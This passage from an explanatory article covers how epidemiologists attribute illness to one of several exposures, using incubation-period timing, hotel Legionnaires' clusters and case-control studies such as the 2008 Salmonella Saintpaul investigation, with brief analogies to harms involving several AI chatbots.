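# Finding the source of a harm among several candidates, in disease outbreaks and AI incidents

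## Why the last contact gets the blame

Source attribution means finding out which of several possible contacts caused an illness or other harm. When a group of people falls ill, epidemiologists list what the patients ate, drank and visited, then try to work out which of these carried the germ. The same problem comes up with AI systems, since a person may consult three chatbots before coming to harm, and any of them may run on a model that another company built. Outbreak patients tend to have a suspect in mind already, very often the last thing they ate.

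Someone bought a sandwich and a soft drink at a restaurant and within two hours had a fever, diarrhea, cramps and chills. They had eaten nothing else that day, so they complained to the restaurant and then asked an American law firm specialising in food poisoning for help. The firm declined the case. Its lawyer Marler (2019) explains in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that *Salmonella*, *Shigella*, *Campylobacter* and the dangerous O157:H7 strain of *E. coli* all take longer than two hours to cause symptoms. *Staphylococcus aureus* can act that fast, but with no other sick customers there was little to connect it to the sandwich. The buyer was very probably wrong to blame the sandwich, though it is hard to be more certain about a single patient without a laboratory test.

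Investigators often meet patients who are convinced that their last meal made them sick. In the Canadian Food Inspection Agency podcast *Food poisoning trivia with 2 epidemiologists*, Tanis Kershaw of the Public Health Agency of Canada describes patients who cannot get through an interview because they keep coming back to that meal. This is a problem because the interviewer needs to know about all their other meals too.

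### How common the belief is

The Food Safety Information Council, an Australian consumer education body, surveyed 1,221 adults online in August 2025 and weighted the answers to match the census. Of these, 66% recalled having food poisoning or "gastro", and 51% of that group, about a third of all respondents, blamed the last thing they ate.

The headline of the Food Safety Information Council's *Most Aussies with food poisoning incorrectly blame the last thing they ate* (2025) implies that all of the 51% who blamed the last thing they ate were mistaken. The poll cannot establish that, because nobody tested the respondents or their food, and some of the 51% were presumably right. The council's *Food safety report card says Aussies could do better* (2026) repeats the figures without the word "incorrectly" and makes only the weaker, more defensible claim that the cause could have been something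 eaten days or even weeks before.

*Beliefs about Meals Eaten Outside the Home as Sources of Gastrointestinal Illness* (Green, Selman and colleagues, 2005) looked more closely at the reasoning behind the belief. It used a telephone survey of 16,435 randomly selected people in nine US states, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its partners ran in 2002 and early 2003. After excluding minors and people with chronic stomach conditions, the study had 1,508 respondents who had experienced vomiting or diarrhea in the previous month. Interviewers asked them whether a specific meal outside the home was the cause, and 307 (21.8% after weighting) said yes.

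Those 307 then said how long after the meal they fell ill and why they suspected it. More than half (53.8%) said their first symptoms came within five hours, and the median was 3.8 hours. Timing was the most common reason, given by 42.5%. Another 15.6% said the food had looked or tasted bad or undercooked, and some said, in effect, that they were guessing. Only 6.2% said their companions had got sick too, though a shared illness is much more useful to an investigator.

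Green and colleagues checked whether these people could have had fast-acting food poisoning. Germs that work within a few hours typically cause vomiting, so people who vomited should have reported quick onset more often than people who had only diarrhea. Instead, 46.8% of those who vomited reported onset within five hours, compared with 60.0% of those who had only diarrhea, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that many respondents may wrongly expect food poisoning to strike soon after the meal.

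The study is decent evidence of what people believe, but the researchers point out that it doesn't establish causes. At most 47.4% of the people interviewers reached took part. The interviewers also asked only about meals outside the home, so the study cannot show whether people blame restaurants more readily than food they made at home.

### Why recency misleads

The main reason patients blame the wrong contact is the incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms. It lasts days for many common germs and up to 50 days for hepatitis A, so a patient who thinks back over only the last few hours will often miss the source. *Norovirus Surveillance among Callers to Foodborne Illness Complaint Hotline, Minnesota, USA, 2011–2013* (Saupe, Kaehler and colleagues, 2013) reports stool tests for 241 people who called the state's hotline for suspected food poisoning, of whom 127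 (52.7%) had norovirus. The typical incubation period for norovirus is 36 hours, according to Marler. The paper does not report which meals the callers blamed, but any caller with norovirus who blamed a meal from the afternoon they fell ill was probably wrong.

Sometimes the last meal really is the source. *Characterization of A Staphylococcal Food Poisoning Outbreak in A Workplace Canteen* describes an outbreak in the summer of 2017 among workers rebuilding an earthquake-hit town in central Italy. They fell ill shortly after a catered dinner, and 23 of them went to the emergency room. Unlike the sandwich buyer, they had dozens of colleagues who had eaten the same meal.

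*Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018) estimated how often the last restaurant a person visited was the source of their food poisoning. The team's program, FINDER, used anonymous Google search and location records to find restaurants whose visitors later searched for signs of food poisoning. For the restaurants it flagged, the team checked everywhere the ill customers had eaten out. The most recent restaurant was the likely source in 62% of cases, the one before it in 19.4%, the third to last in 11.5%, and an earlier one in 7.2%. If these figures are right, the last restaurant is the best single guess but is wrong almost two times in five. They are statistical inferences without laboratory confirmation, and they leave out everything people ate at home.

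Memory makes the problem worse, because someone who remembers today's lunch but not last Tuesday's can only blame today's. Kershaw points out that nobody with a stomach ache is thinking about something they ate two months ago. Fred Jamieson, a recall specialist on the same podcast, remembers asking patients what they had eaten, hearing that they weren't sure, and hoping that a paper receipt would turn up.

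People also find it easier to blame a suspect they can name. A restaurant has an address and a manager who can take a complaint, unlike a badly washed chopping board at home. HealthyWA's *Food safety*, a page of official advice from Western Australia, says "it is easier to blame someone else." Of the 44,119 reports on the complaint website Iwaspoisoned.com that identified a type of business, 95.5% named a restaurant (Quade and Nsoesie, 2017, *A Platform for Crowdsourced Foodborne Illness Surveillance*). But the site asks people to name a business and has no category for home kitchens, which partly explains the high percentage.

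Restaurants do make many people ill, but their share of outbreaks in two sets of records is far below 95%. Homes were the setting for 46.4% of the 767 outbreaks in *Epidemiological characteristics of foodborne disease outbreaks in Chongqing from 2003 to 2023*, and hotels and restaurants for 25.0%. *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report* shows the reverse order for norovirus in Europe, with 46.2% of the outbreaks with strong evidence in restaurants, takeaways and similar places, and about 23% in homes.

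News coverage can also suggest which product to blame. On April 1, 2022, the *New York Post* reported that at least 139 people had complained of vomiting and diarrhea after eating a particular breakfast cereal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually logged 558 reports about the cereal, all but two of them after that date, according to *Recent Use of Novel Data Streams During Foodborne Illness Cluster Investigations* (Bazaco, Carstens and colleagues, 2025). A private complaint site collected 6,272 more. Inspectors visited the factories and suppliers, and laboratories tested the cereal, but nobody found a cause. Bazaco and colleagues write that the evidence pointed away from a microbial outbreak.

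Complaints are still useful evidence. Minnesota's hotline leads to virtually all the norovirus outbreaks that the state detects, although only about 7% of calls belong to a known outbreak. In August 2015, Iwaspoisoned.com received dozens of reports within three days about one Chipotle restaurant in Simi Valley, California, and two weeks later the county confirmed a norovirus outbreak there. The value of complaints depends on whether they are independent. If forty strangers separately name the same restaurant, that is good evidence against it. Complaints from several thousand people may add very little if they have all read the same news story.

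### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A contact that could have caused the harm | A traveller eats a salad two days before falling ill. |
| Site of exposure | The place or product where the person met the hazard | The traveller ate the salad at a roadside restaurant. |
| Origin | The point furthest upstream where the hazard arose | Dirty irrigation water reached the lettuce on a farm. |
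| Vehicle | The food, water or other material that carried the germ to the person | The lettuce carried the germ from the farm to the traveller. |
| Case definition | The written rule that decides who counts as part of an outbreak | Anyone in the county who vomited in the last week of May counts. |
| Model | A trained program that turns an input into an output | A language model answers a question about a medicine. |
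| Provider | The company that makes an AI model or system | A laboratory trains the language model and sells access to it. |
| Deployer | The company that puts the model or system to use for others | A pharmacy chain builds the model into a chatbot for customers. |
| Agent | An AI system that takes actions in several steps, often by calling tools or other agents | An assistant reads a prescription, compares prices and places an order. |

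People mix up site and origin more than anything else in this table, and investigators can know one without the other. At the Country Cottage restaurant in Locust Grove, Oklahoma, *E. coli* made hundreds of people ill one August and killed one. State officials were satisfied that the restaurant was the site, but they found no trace of the germ there and never learned how it got in (Evans, 2009, *Source of Okla. E. coli outbreak a mystery*). The European food safety authority's *Manual for Reporting on Food-borne Outbreaks* (2009) has separate headings for the setting of an outbreak and the place where the problem originated.

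When norovirus broke out among customers of an Illinois restaurant in November 2022, Hanley, Altman and Phillips (2023), in *Notes from the Field*, counted as a probable case anyone who had dined there between November 19 and 26 and then had vomiting or at least three loose stools within 24 hours. A positive stool test turned a probable case into a confirmed one. This rule is easy to apply, but the *outbreak case* entry in EFSA's reporting manual advises against including exposure in a case definition. If only diners can count as cases, then every case will have dined at the restaurant, and that fact can't help show that the restaurant was responsible. This matters little when other evidence has already identified the restaurant as the source, but it would seriously weaken an inquiry that began by defining its cases as people who had used a particular chatbot.

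### Three structures

"What was the source?" sounds like one question. It has different answers depending on how the candidates relate to each other.

With **parallel exposures**, a person encounters several separate candidates, any of which could have caused the harm alone, such as three hotels in a fortnight or three chatbots in a week. "The source" here means the one exposure that did cause it. Jamieson once investigated *E. coli* infections among high-school students who bought breakfast at one chain and then went on to others, so one student might eat five or six different ground-beef products in a day. Their debit card records eventually pointed to a single location and a donair, a spiced-meat sandwich. The real source may also be missing from the list of candidates.

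In a **chain**, a hazard passes from one party to the next. A farm sells lettuce to a processor, which sells salad to a restaurant. In the AI version, a company builds an app on a general-purpose base model made by another company, and an agent acts on the app's output. "The source" can then mean either the site of the harm or the origin of the hazard, and people who use the word differently can misunderstand each other for months. In 2013, customers who fell ill after eating at Olive Garden sued its parent company, Darden Restaurants. WBUR (2013) reported that the FDA traced the restaurant clusters in Iowa and Nebraska, including illnesses at Olive Garden and Red Lobster, to salad mix from a common supplier further up the chain, Taylor Farms de Mexico. Even that supplier may not be the origin, because a parasite can reach lettuce in the field.

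In **joint contributions**, no single candidate is enough to cause the harm, so the source is the combination. Suppose a supplier delivers an egg with *Salmonella* inside, and a cook leaves the dessert half raw. Either a clean egg or thorough cooking would have prevented the illness. Marler describes a real case at a restaurant banquet in Washington State in 2006, where staff also pooled dozens or even hundreds of raw eggs in one bucket overnight, which let a single bad egg contaminate the rest. An AI equivalent would be a chatbot that states a dose ten times too high and an ordering agent that never checks doses against a maximum.

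Real cases mix these structures. The egg passed down a chain before someone undercooked it. A useful test is whether the hazard could already cause harm, without anything added, when it left the upstream link. If it could, the later links only carried it. If a later link had to add something first, the contributions were joint.

Causing a harm is also different from being to blame for it. A restaurant that serves a supplier's salad mix exactly as it arrived may cause dozens of illnesses without being careless, since its staff have no practical way to see a parasite. A restaurant can also be blamed when its role in an illness is unproven. When contaminated food is long gone, Marler builds cases partly from a restaurant's past inspection failures, and in one Seattle-area outbreak that record made it too risky for the restaurant to contest liability even though nobody had identified the germ.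 A bad record makes a kitchen a more likely source, but it is stronger evidence of carelessness than of causation, and a filthy kitchen may not have caused a particular illness. The same is true of a deployer with a poor safety record whose chatbot was one of the three.

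## Using time to choose among the places a patient visited

An investigator who knows when a patient's symptoms began, and where the patient was on each day before that, can rank the possible sources before any laboratory tests. The ranking depends on the incubation period, which varies even between patients infected with the same germ. Two people who share a contaminated salad may fall ill a day apart. A distribution, which lists the possible durations with a probability for each, therefore describes the incubation period more accurately than the single number most leaflets give.

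### How long different germs take

*Incubation periods of enteric illnesses in foodborne outbreaks, United States, 1998–2013* (Chai, Gu and colleagues at CDC, 2019) compiles incubation periods from roughly 4,100 outbreaks in which a laboratory had confirmed the germ. The table gives each germ's median incubation period and the range that covers the middle 70% of outbreaks.

| Germ | Median | Middle 70% of outbreaks |
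|---|---|---|
| *Staphylococcus aureus*, *Bacillus cereus* and *Clostridium perfringens*, which act through toxins | 4 to 10 hours | 2 to 14 hours |
| *Vibrio parahaemolyticus* | 17 hours | 11 to 33 hours |
| Norovirus | 32 hours | 27 to 37 hours |
| *Salmonella* | 32 hours | 17 to 67 hours |
| *Shigella* | 45 hours | 31 to 53 hours |
| *Campylobacter* | 62 hours | 37 to 92 hours |
| Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli* (the group that includes O157:H7) | 87 hours | 57 to 112 hours |
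| Hepatitis A | 28 days | 24 to 31 days |

The figures in the table are medians of medians, because states report one typical incubation period per outbreak, not one per patient. The table therefore understates how much incubation periods vary between patients. For *Salmonella*, CDC's guidance to investigators gives a range of six hours to ten days. Some of the variation comes from the dose. In trials cited by Chai and colleagues, volunteers who swallowed a billion typhoid bacteria fell ill after a median of five days, and those who swallowed a hundred thousand fell ill after a median of nine.

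Even so, the table is enough to show that many last meals are unlikely sources. Suppose someone with an O157:H7 infection ate at a steakhouse 15 hours before the first cramps. Chai and colleagues consider this type of *E. coli* an unlikely cause of any outbreak with a typical incubation period under 37 hours. The steakhouse is therefore an unlikely source, and the interviewer should ask about meals eaten two to five days before the cramps. Timing can also help identify the germ when the meal is already known. If wedding guests typically fall ill 30 hours after the dinner, *Staphylococcus* is very unlikely and norovirus is worth testing for.

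Legionnaires' disease suits this method particularly well. It is a severe pneumonia that people catch by breathing in tiny droplets of water containing *Legionella* bacteria, for instance from a shower, whirlpool spa or cooling tower. Symptoms usually appear 2 to 10 days after infection, long enough for a tourist to sleep in several hotels. Of the 307 patients in Buchholz, Brodhun and Lehfeld (2024), *Incidence of Legionnaires' Disease among Travelers Visiting Hotels in Germany, 2015–2019*, 33 had stayed in two to six German hotels.

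To measure how incubation periods vary, researchers need patients who were exposed to the source only briefly. A 1999 flower show in the Netherlands provided an unusually clean sample, because 136 of the visitors who fell ill had gone only once. *A Large Outbreak of Legionnaires' Disease at a Flower Show* (Den Boer, Yzerman and colleagues, 2002) reports that these people became ill 2 to 19 days after their visit, with a median of 7 days, and that 16% took more than 10 days.

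Patients outside large outbreaks are harder to use for estimating the incubation period, since many were exposed to the likely source on several days. In *How valid is the 2- to 10-day incubation period*, Lehfeld, Petzold and colleagues (2023) assigned each of 23 Berlin patients six points, split equally among the days of exposure. A patient exposed only once, five days before symptoms began, had all six points on day 5, while a patient exposed on three days had two points on each. Day 6 had the most points, the median was 5 days, and 89% of the points fell within 10 days. The sample is small, and the team asked only about the 14 days before symptoms, so it could not have detected longer incubation periods.

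### The timing formula

An investigator can combine a distribution like this with a list of the places a patient stayed:

P(site *i*) ∝ *r*ᵢ × Σ *f*(*d*), summed over the days *d* that the patient spent at site *i*

Here *d* is the number of days before the first symptoms, *f*(*d*) is the probability that the incubation period lasts *d* days, and *r*ᵢ is the risk of infection per day at site *i*. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the formula gives each site a score, and dividing that score by the total of all the scores turns it into a probability. The formula applies Bayes' theorem, with *r*ᵢ as the investigator's estimate of the site's risk before looking at the dates.

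A hypothetical patient has Legionnaires' disease. Counting back from the first symptoms, the patient spent days 1 and 2 at hotel C, days 3 and 4 at hotel B, days 5 to 8 at hotel A, and days 9 and 10 at home. The weights in the table are invented, but they peak at about the same time as the Berlin distribution.

| Place | Days before onset | Incubation weight | Probability at equal risk | Probability if B is five times as risky |
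|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel C (the last) | 1–2 | 0.08 | 8% | 4% |
| Hotel B | 3–4 | 0.26 | 26% | 64% |
| Hotel A | 5–8 | 0.53 | 53% | 26% |
| Home | 9–10 | 0.13 | 13% | 6% |

If every place was equally risky per day, each place's weight is the probability that it was the source. Hotel C, the last one, gets 8%, and hotel A, which the patient may barely remember, gets 53%. Hotel A's probability is high because the patient spent four days there and those days fall at the peak of the distribution. Hotel C would have to be more than six times as risky per day as hotel A to be an equally likely source.

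Now suppose another guest of hotel B caught Legionnaires' disease last year, and the investigator therefore rates B as five times as risky as the others. B's score rises from 0.26 to 1.30 and the total rises from 1.00 to 2.04, so the probability that B was the source is 1.30 / 2.04, or 64%. Hotel A's probability falls to 26%.

A factor of five is realistic. Buchholz and colleagues found 0.23 first cases per million guest nights in German hotels. After a hotel's first case, the rate of second cases was 1.3 per million nights, about 5.5 times as high. After a second case, the rate of third cases was 40 times the rate of first cases. These ratios are somewhat rough, partly because the researchers counted each patient against every hotel the patient named, including hotels unrelated to the infection.

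The choice of *r*ᵢ is also the easiest part of the method to abuse. An investigator who already suspects the last hotel can make it come out as the most likely source by assuming it is twelve times as risky as the rest. It is safer to set the risks before looking at the dates, give a reason for each, and then check how much the answer changes when the risks are varied.

The ten-day limit also affects the probabilities. If 11% of incubation periods last longer than ten days, as in Berlin, and the patient was at home the whole time before those ten days, the probability for home at equal risk rises from 13% to about 23%. Investigators sometimes look further back for this reason. According to the *Preliminary report* on an outbreak in Albertville, France, in September 2025, investigators asked patients about the previous 14 days and mapped every place they had been, including shops and workplaces.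 The list needs to be complete because the formula divides 100% among the places on it, so a missing source gets a probability of zero.

### Testing an official verdict

The same reasoning can show that a source cannot explain an outbreak. In the winter of 2003–2004, 86 people in the Pas-de-Calais region of northern France caught Legionnaires' disease and 18 of them died. Officials blamed a factory's cooling towers, although the towers had not been running the whole time. Investigators had found the outbreak strain in the towers, but also in an aerated wastewater basin on the same site, a high-pressure cleaner and a car wash.

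In *Probabilistic Analysis of a French Legionellosis Outbreak*, Wallet, Fontenay and Cabanes (2022) spread each patient's possible time of infection over the 2 to 10 days before symptoms, then checked which of the four facilities had been running at those times. Under one of the two incubation distributions they used, 30 of the 86 patients could not have breathed in droplets from the towers, and under the other, 36 could not. Droplets from the wastewater basin could have reached all 86.

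Both distributions end at ten days, so some of those 30 or 36 patients may have had longer incubation periods. But if 5 to 16% of patients take more than ten days to fall ill, as in the outbreaks that Lehfeld and colleagues reviewed, that would explain only about 4 to 14 of the 86 patients, so the towers very probably weren't the only source.

The evidence that the basin was the source is weaker than the evidence that the towers were not. Timing can never rule out a facility that runs without a break, because it could have infected a patient on any date. Other evidence does point to the basin. Air samples taken downwind while the towers were off contained a lot of *Legionella*, and the outbreak ended only after workers disconnected the basin's ventilators. Two of the three researchers work for the electricity company EDF, which has cooling towers of its own.

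### The European rule for hotels

Guests usually fall ill after they have left, often in another country, so a local doctor is unlikely to notice that two patients stayed at the same hotel. European countries therefore send their travel-related cases of Legionnaires' disease to a common database at the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). *European Legionnaires' Disease Surveillance Network (ELDSNet)* (Payne Hallström, de Jong and Robesyn, 2017) defines a cluster as two or more people who stayed at the same commercial accommodation site 2 to 10 days before their symptoms began and who fell ill within the same two-year period. In 60% of clusters in 2015, different countries reported the first two patients, and those countries would probably have missed the clusters on their own.

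After one case, the hotel gets a checklist of good practice, though many countries inspect anyway. After a second case, the authorities should inspect the hotel and assess the risk, report to ECDC within two weeks, and send full results within six. ECDC may publish the hotel's name if the reports don't arrive or the hotel's precautions are unsatisfactory. In May 2026, ECDC's *Accommodation site list for Legionnaires' disease* had eleven entries. According to ECDC's web page for the *European Legionnaires' Disease Surveillance Network (ELDSNet)* procedures, they are under revision, with a new version planned for spring 2026.

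One case is weak evidence against a hotel, since the patient could have caught Legionnaires' disease at home, at work or from a nearby cooling tower. Of the 309 German hotels that Buchholz and colleagues studied, 281 had only one case in five years. The absence of other patients is also weak evidence that a hotel is safe. A dish that forty people eat without getting ill is probably fine, but *Legionella* makes so few people ill that a contaminated hotel can have thousands of healthy guests. Even in German hotels with two previous cases, a third case occurred only about nine times per million guest nights.

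A second case is much harder to explain by chance, at least in a small hotel. At the average German rate, a hotel with 200 beds that is 70% full has about a 1 in 40 chance of a case in any two years. For a hotel with 1,920 beds, the largest in the German data, the chance is about 1 in 5. Two cases are therefore much stronger evidence against a small hotel than against a very large one, although the European rule treats both the same. Europe has so many hotels that some clusters are bound to be coincidences, and Payne Hallström and colleagues warn that the source of a cluster may be outside the hotel.

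The rule also doesn't single out one hotel when a patient stayed in several, so a patient who slept in three counts as a case at all three. If two of those hotels already had a recent case, both become clusters, and the network calls the combination a "complex cluster". *Beauté, Sandin and colleagues* left such clusters out of their study of repeat cases because the link to any one hotel is weaker.

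*Factors associated with Legionnaires' disease recurrence in hotel and holiday rental accommodation* (2019) followed 357 European sites with ordinary clusters. A quarter of them had another case after the authorities had reported on the precautions taken. Sites with two or more cases before the cluster had an 85% higher risk of another case than sites with none, which supports using a hotel's history to set *r*ᵢ. Finding *Legionella* in the water made no difference to this risk. More thorough disinfection after a positive sample may have hidden the test's predictive value, but the result is still a reason not to conclude that a hotel was the source from a water test alone.

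### Should old cases count?

The two-year limit is a convention, and until 2001 it was six months. After the change, the number of clusters rose from 28 in 2000 to 72 in 2001, and 29 of the 72 would not have met the old definition.

Rota, Bella and colleagues (2018), in *Travel-associated Legionnaires' disease*, proposed dropping the time limit, so that any second case at a site would count, however long after the first it occurred. They applied both rules to 2,921 people who had travelled in Italy or the Balearic Islands between 2005 and 2015. Under the existing rule, 385 sites with 1,151 cases qualified. The proposed rule added 63 sites (16.4%) and 225 cases (19.5%).

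Their best argument is that *Legionella* can live in a building's pipes for a very long time. They mention two guests of one hotel who fell ill 24 years apart, in 1987 and 2011, with strains that the laboratory could not tell apart. *Eight years of Legionnaires' disease transmission in travellers to a condominium complex* reports that investigators in Las Vegas found the same type in one tower's drinking water in 2001, 2002 and 2008.

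Counting cases over a longer period also produces more coincidences. At the German rate, the chance of a case at a 200-bed hotel rises from about 1 in 40 over two years to about 1 in 8 over eleven. Rota and colleagues did not estimate how many of their 63 extra sites were linked only by coincidence, and they left the costs and benefits of the extra inspections to later studies. Their proposal is a reasonable rule for deciding which hotels to inspect, since an unnecessary inspection does limited harm, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which hotel infected a particular patient.

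### Two travellers and a French hotel, 2005

In the summer of 2005 the European network received reports of two women with Legionnaires' disease who lived in different countries. *Legionnaires' disease and travel in Europe* (Cano, Jarraud and colleagues, 2006) describes how French and Spanish investigators chose among the places the women had visited. Both women had travelled in France and Spain. The first, aged 45, fell ill in Girona, in north-eastern Spain, and the second, aged 56, fell ill in France. Both recovered.

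The two patients' lists of accommodation had one entry in common, a hotel in a French city where each had spent a single night. Their stays were within 45 days of each other, so the two cases met the definition of a cluster.

But there were good alternatives. The second woman had spent a day in Zaragoza during an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease that affected 30 people there, and she had also stayed at three other hotels. The first had spent five days at her private residence in Girona before she fell ill. At equal risk per day, the timing formula would probably have favoured those five days over one night in France. For the second woman, a day in a city with a known outbreak would have justified a very high *r*ᵢ for Zaragoza. An investigator with nothing but dates and places could easily have counted her as the 31st Zaragoza patient and treated the French hotel as a coincidence. (Nobody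 can run the numbers for her from the published letter, which places her trip after her first symptoms, evidently a misprint.)

Doctors had tested both women's urine and also grown the bacteria from each of them. The French and Spanish reference laboratories compared six of the bacteria's genes, using the same protocol, and recorded each result as six numbers. The bacteria from both women gave 2, 3, 18, 15, 2, 1. The bacteria from four patients in the Zaragoza outbreak all gave 3, 4, 1, 1, 14, 9, which differs in every position. The investigators concluded that the second woman's illness was unrelated to the Zaragoza outbreak and that both women had probably caught the disease at the French hotel.

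The conclusion about Zaragoza is stronger than the one about the hotel, although the laboratory typed bacteria from only 4 of the 30 Zaragoza patients and could have missed a second strain. The evidence against the hotel is good but circumstantial. The hotel took precautions, but the investigators could not obtain any bacteria from it to compare with those of the two women, and they had no samples from the other places the women had stayed. The women could have caught the same type of *Legionella* in two different places, though it would then be quite a coincidence that they had also stayed at the same hotel.

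### Two hotels on St. Croix, 2024 to 2025

In November 2024 the health department of the US Virgin Islands learned of two people who had stayed at different hotels on St. Croix and gone home with Legionnaires' disease. *Legionellosis Outbreaks Associated with Two Hotels* (Gallalee, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) treats the two outbreaks as unrelated. The investigators had only one hotel to consider for each patient, but they still had to work out whether that hotel was responsible.

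A 73-year-old man stayed at hotel A from October 21 to 29 and fell ill on October 30. His stay covered days 1 to 9 before his symptoms, almost the whole usual window. His travel companion, aged 71, shared his rooms and fell ill on November 4, so her stay covered days 6 to 14. Her case was only probable, because she took antibiotics and nobody tested her for *Legionella*. The dates fit the hotel well, but they would also fit any other place on St. Croix that the two visited together. Both said they had used the showers and sinks in their rooms and had no other contact with water that might have infected them.

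Inspectors took 21 samples at hotel A and found *Legionella pneumophila*, the species behind most cases, in samples from a guest-room shower, a rainwater cistern and a supply pipe. Confirming the hotel as the source also requires comparing serogroups, the subdivisions that laboratories use within the species. The man's diagnosis came from a urine test that mainly detects serogroup 1, which inspectors found only in the pipe. The bacteria in the shower belonged to other serogroups, so they probably weren't the strain that infected him. The pipe could still have fed the infecting strain into his room before the inspectors came.

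The evidence against hotel B is stronger. A 53-year-old woman arrived on October 31, fell ill there on November 7, and later went into intensive care. A relative who had shared her rooms had matching symptoms and antibodies to the germ. Three more relatives felt ill, but their urine tests were negative. At this hotel, 22 of 40 samples were positive, 19 of them for serogroup 1, and they came from sinks and showers in all three of the family's rooms.

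Without waiting for proof, the health department made hotel A close one guest room and hotel B close completely until repairs and new tests were finished. Hotel B passed its last tests in April 2025. The department had heard about hotel B only because a member of the public reported the sick woman.

Investigators could not compare either hotel's bacteria with a patient's, because no doctor had collected a sample from deep in a patient's airways. This is normal, because urine tests are quick and cheap, but they leave the laboratory with no bacteria to type. ECDC's *Legionnaires' disease* (2026) reports that only 8.3% of the 15,362 European cases in 2024 had a culture. Water samples often come late as well. In Crete, inspectors took the first one a median of 47.5 days after the patient's symptoms began, according to *Environmental Investigations of Travel-Associated Legionnaires' Disease Cases*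 (2026). That delay gives a hotel more than six weeks to flush its pipes.

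## Comparing the ill with the well, and two outbreaks blamed on the wrong food

Timing can help an investigator choose between two hotels, but not between foods eaten at the same meal. If someone eats salsa, tortilla chips and guacamole within an hour, the incubation period fits all three equally well. To tell them apart, epidemiologists compare people who fell ill with people who stayed well, and look for a food that the ill ate much more often.

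### Cohort studies and case-control studies

If investigators can list everyone who attended a meal, they can run a cohort study. They ask every guest, ill or well, about every dish, then work out the attack rate, which is the percentage who fell ill, among those who ate each dish and those who didn't. Suppose 60 wedding guests ate the chicken and 30 of them got sick, while 4 of the 40 who skipped it did. The attack rates are 50% and 10%, and dividing the first by the second gives a relative risk of 5.

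This doesn't work for a nationwide outbreak, because nobody has a list of all the people who ate a tomato in May. Investigators run a case-control study instead. They start with the patients (the cases), find comparable people who stayed well (the controls), and ask both groups about the same foods. Attack rates would be meaningless here, since the investigators themselves decide how many well people to recruit. They calculate an odds ratio:

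odds ratio = (ill who ate it × well who did not) / (ill who did not × well who ate it)

An odds ratio of 1 means that the ill and the well ate the food equally often. Recruiting twice as many controls doubles one number in the numerator and one in the denominator, so the ratio stays about the same. When the illness is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk that a cohort study would find.

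Controls should resemble the patients in anything that affects what people eat, such as age and where they live. Many studies therefore match each patient to one or more controls and report a matched odds ratio. When each patient has one control, this is the number of pairs in which only the patient ate the food, divided by the number in which only the control did. Pairs in which both or neither ate the food don't affect the ratio.

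Knowing that most patients ate a particular food tells investigators very little unless they can compare the patients with people who stayed well. *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* (Mody, Greene and colleagues, 2011) describes an outbreak at a Texas restaurant where 41 of the 47 patients in the study (87%) had eaten tortilla chips, but so had 33 of 40 well diners (83%). Likewise, most harmed people may have used a particular chatbot simply because most people use it.

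### How peppers can hide behind tomatoes

Comparing the ill with the well can still implicate the wrong food if people tend to eat two foods together. In this hypothetical example, investigators question 100 ill and 100 well people about an outbreak in which the peppers are contaminated and the tomatoes are harmless.

| | Ill | Well | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate peppers | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 16 |
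| Ate tomatoes | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 3.3 |
| Ate tomatoes, among pepper eaters | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 1 |
| Ate tomatoes, among everyone else | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 1 |

The odds ratio for peppers is (80 × 80) / (20 × 20), or 16. Tomatoes made nobody ill, but their odds ratio is (82 × 42) / (18 × 58), or 3.3, because 90% of pepper eaters also ate tomatoes, compared with 50% of everyone else. Epidemiologists call this confounding. When pepper eaters and everyone else are analyzed separately, as in the last two rows, the odds ratio for tomatoes falls to 1. When there are many foods to separate, statisticians use regression models that do much the same thing.

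Adjusting for peppers depends on knowing who ate them. Suppose that only a quarter of the people who ate peppers remember doing so, whether they are ill or well. Then just 20 patients and 5 well people report peppers. The odds ratio for reported peppers is 4.75, which is still higher than for tomatoes, but peppers seem to account for at most 20 of the 100 patients, while tomatoes could account for 82, so tomatoes look like the better explanation. Adjusting for peppers hardly helps, because the people who don't report them include 60 patients who ate them and forgot. Among all those who don't report peppers, the odds ratio for tomatoes is about 3.1.

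In practice, peppers might not even get onto the questionnaire. Investigators usually interview a few patients first and then test only the foods that many of them mention, because testing 100 harmless foods at the usual 5% significance level would produce about five false alarms. But this means a food that people tend to forget may never be tested. Williams, Whitlock and Wise write in *Acute Enteric Disease Outbreaks*, a chapter of CDC's field manual, that people are especially likely to forget garnishes, condiments, ice in drinks and ingredients of a larger dish.

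### Tomatoes and jalapeños, 2008

On May 22, 2008, New Mexico's health department told the CDC about four people infected with the same strain of *Salmonella* Saintpaul, an uncommon type, and 15 others whose *Salmonella* the laboratory had not yet typed. Interviewers questioned 19 early patients in detail. Only five (26%) mentioned eating any pepper other than a bell pepper, so the questionnaire for the first case-control study didn't ask about jalapeños or serranos.

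CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections Associated with Multiple Raw Produce Items* (2008) reports the results of that study, which compared 51 patients with 106 well people of similar age from the same areas. Raw tomatoes had a matched odds ratio of 5.6 after adjustment for tortillas. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.6 to 30.3. The arithmetic was correct and the patients had reported eating tomatoes more often, but the investigators could not adjust for hot peppers because they had not asked about them.

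The FDA acted quickly, warning people in New Mexico and Texas about certain raw red tomatoes on June 3, when the count stood at 57 cases. On June 7, with 145 cases, it extended the warning to the whole country. In its first press release, the FDA said the outbreak "appears to be linked" to tomatoes, according to *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, a government filing by Verrilli, Mizer and colleagues from a later lawsuit. The FDA never ordered a recall, because it could not work out where the suspect tomatoes came from.

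People kept falling ill. Investigators traced the tomatoes back through their suppliers but found no common packer, distributor or growing area, and the interviews did not link the illnesses to any one variety. Many patients had also eaten Mexican food, which was unexpected if tomatoes were the source, since almost every cuisine uses them. Mody and colleagues write that these observations together raised the possibility that the source was a food nobody had identified.

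In mid-June the investigators got a much better opportunity from a group of patients who had all eaten at one Mexican-style restaurant in Wichita Falls, Texas, within a four-day period. A restaurant has a fixed menu, and its staff know what goes into each dish. The team asked 47 patients and 40 well diners about 244 menu items, including any changes they had made to their orders, then used the recipes to work out which ingredients each person had eaten.

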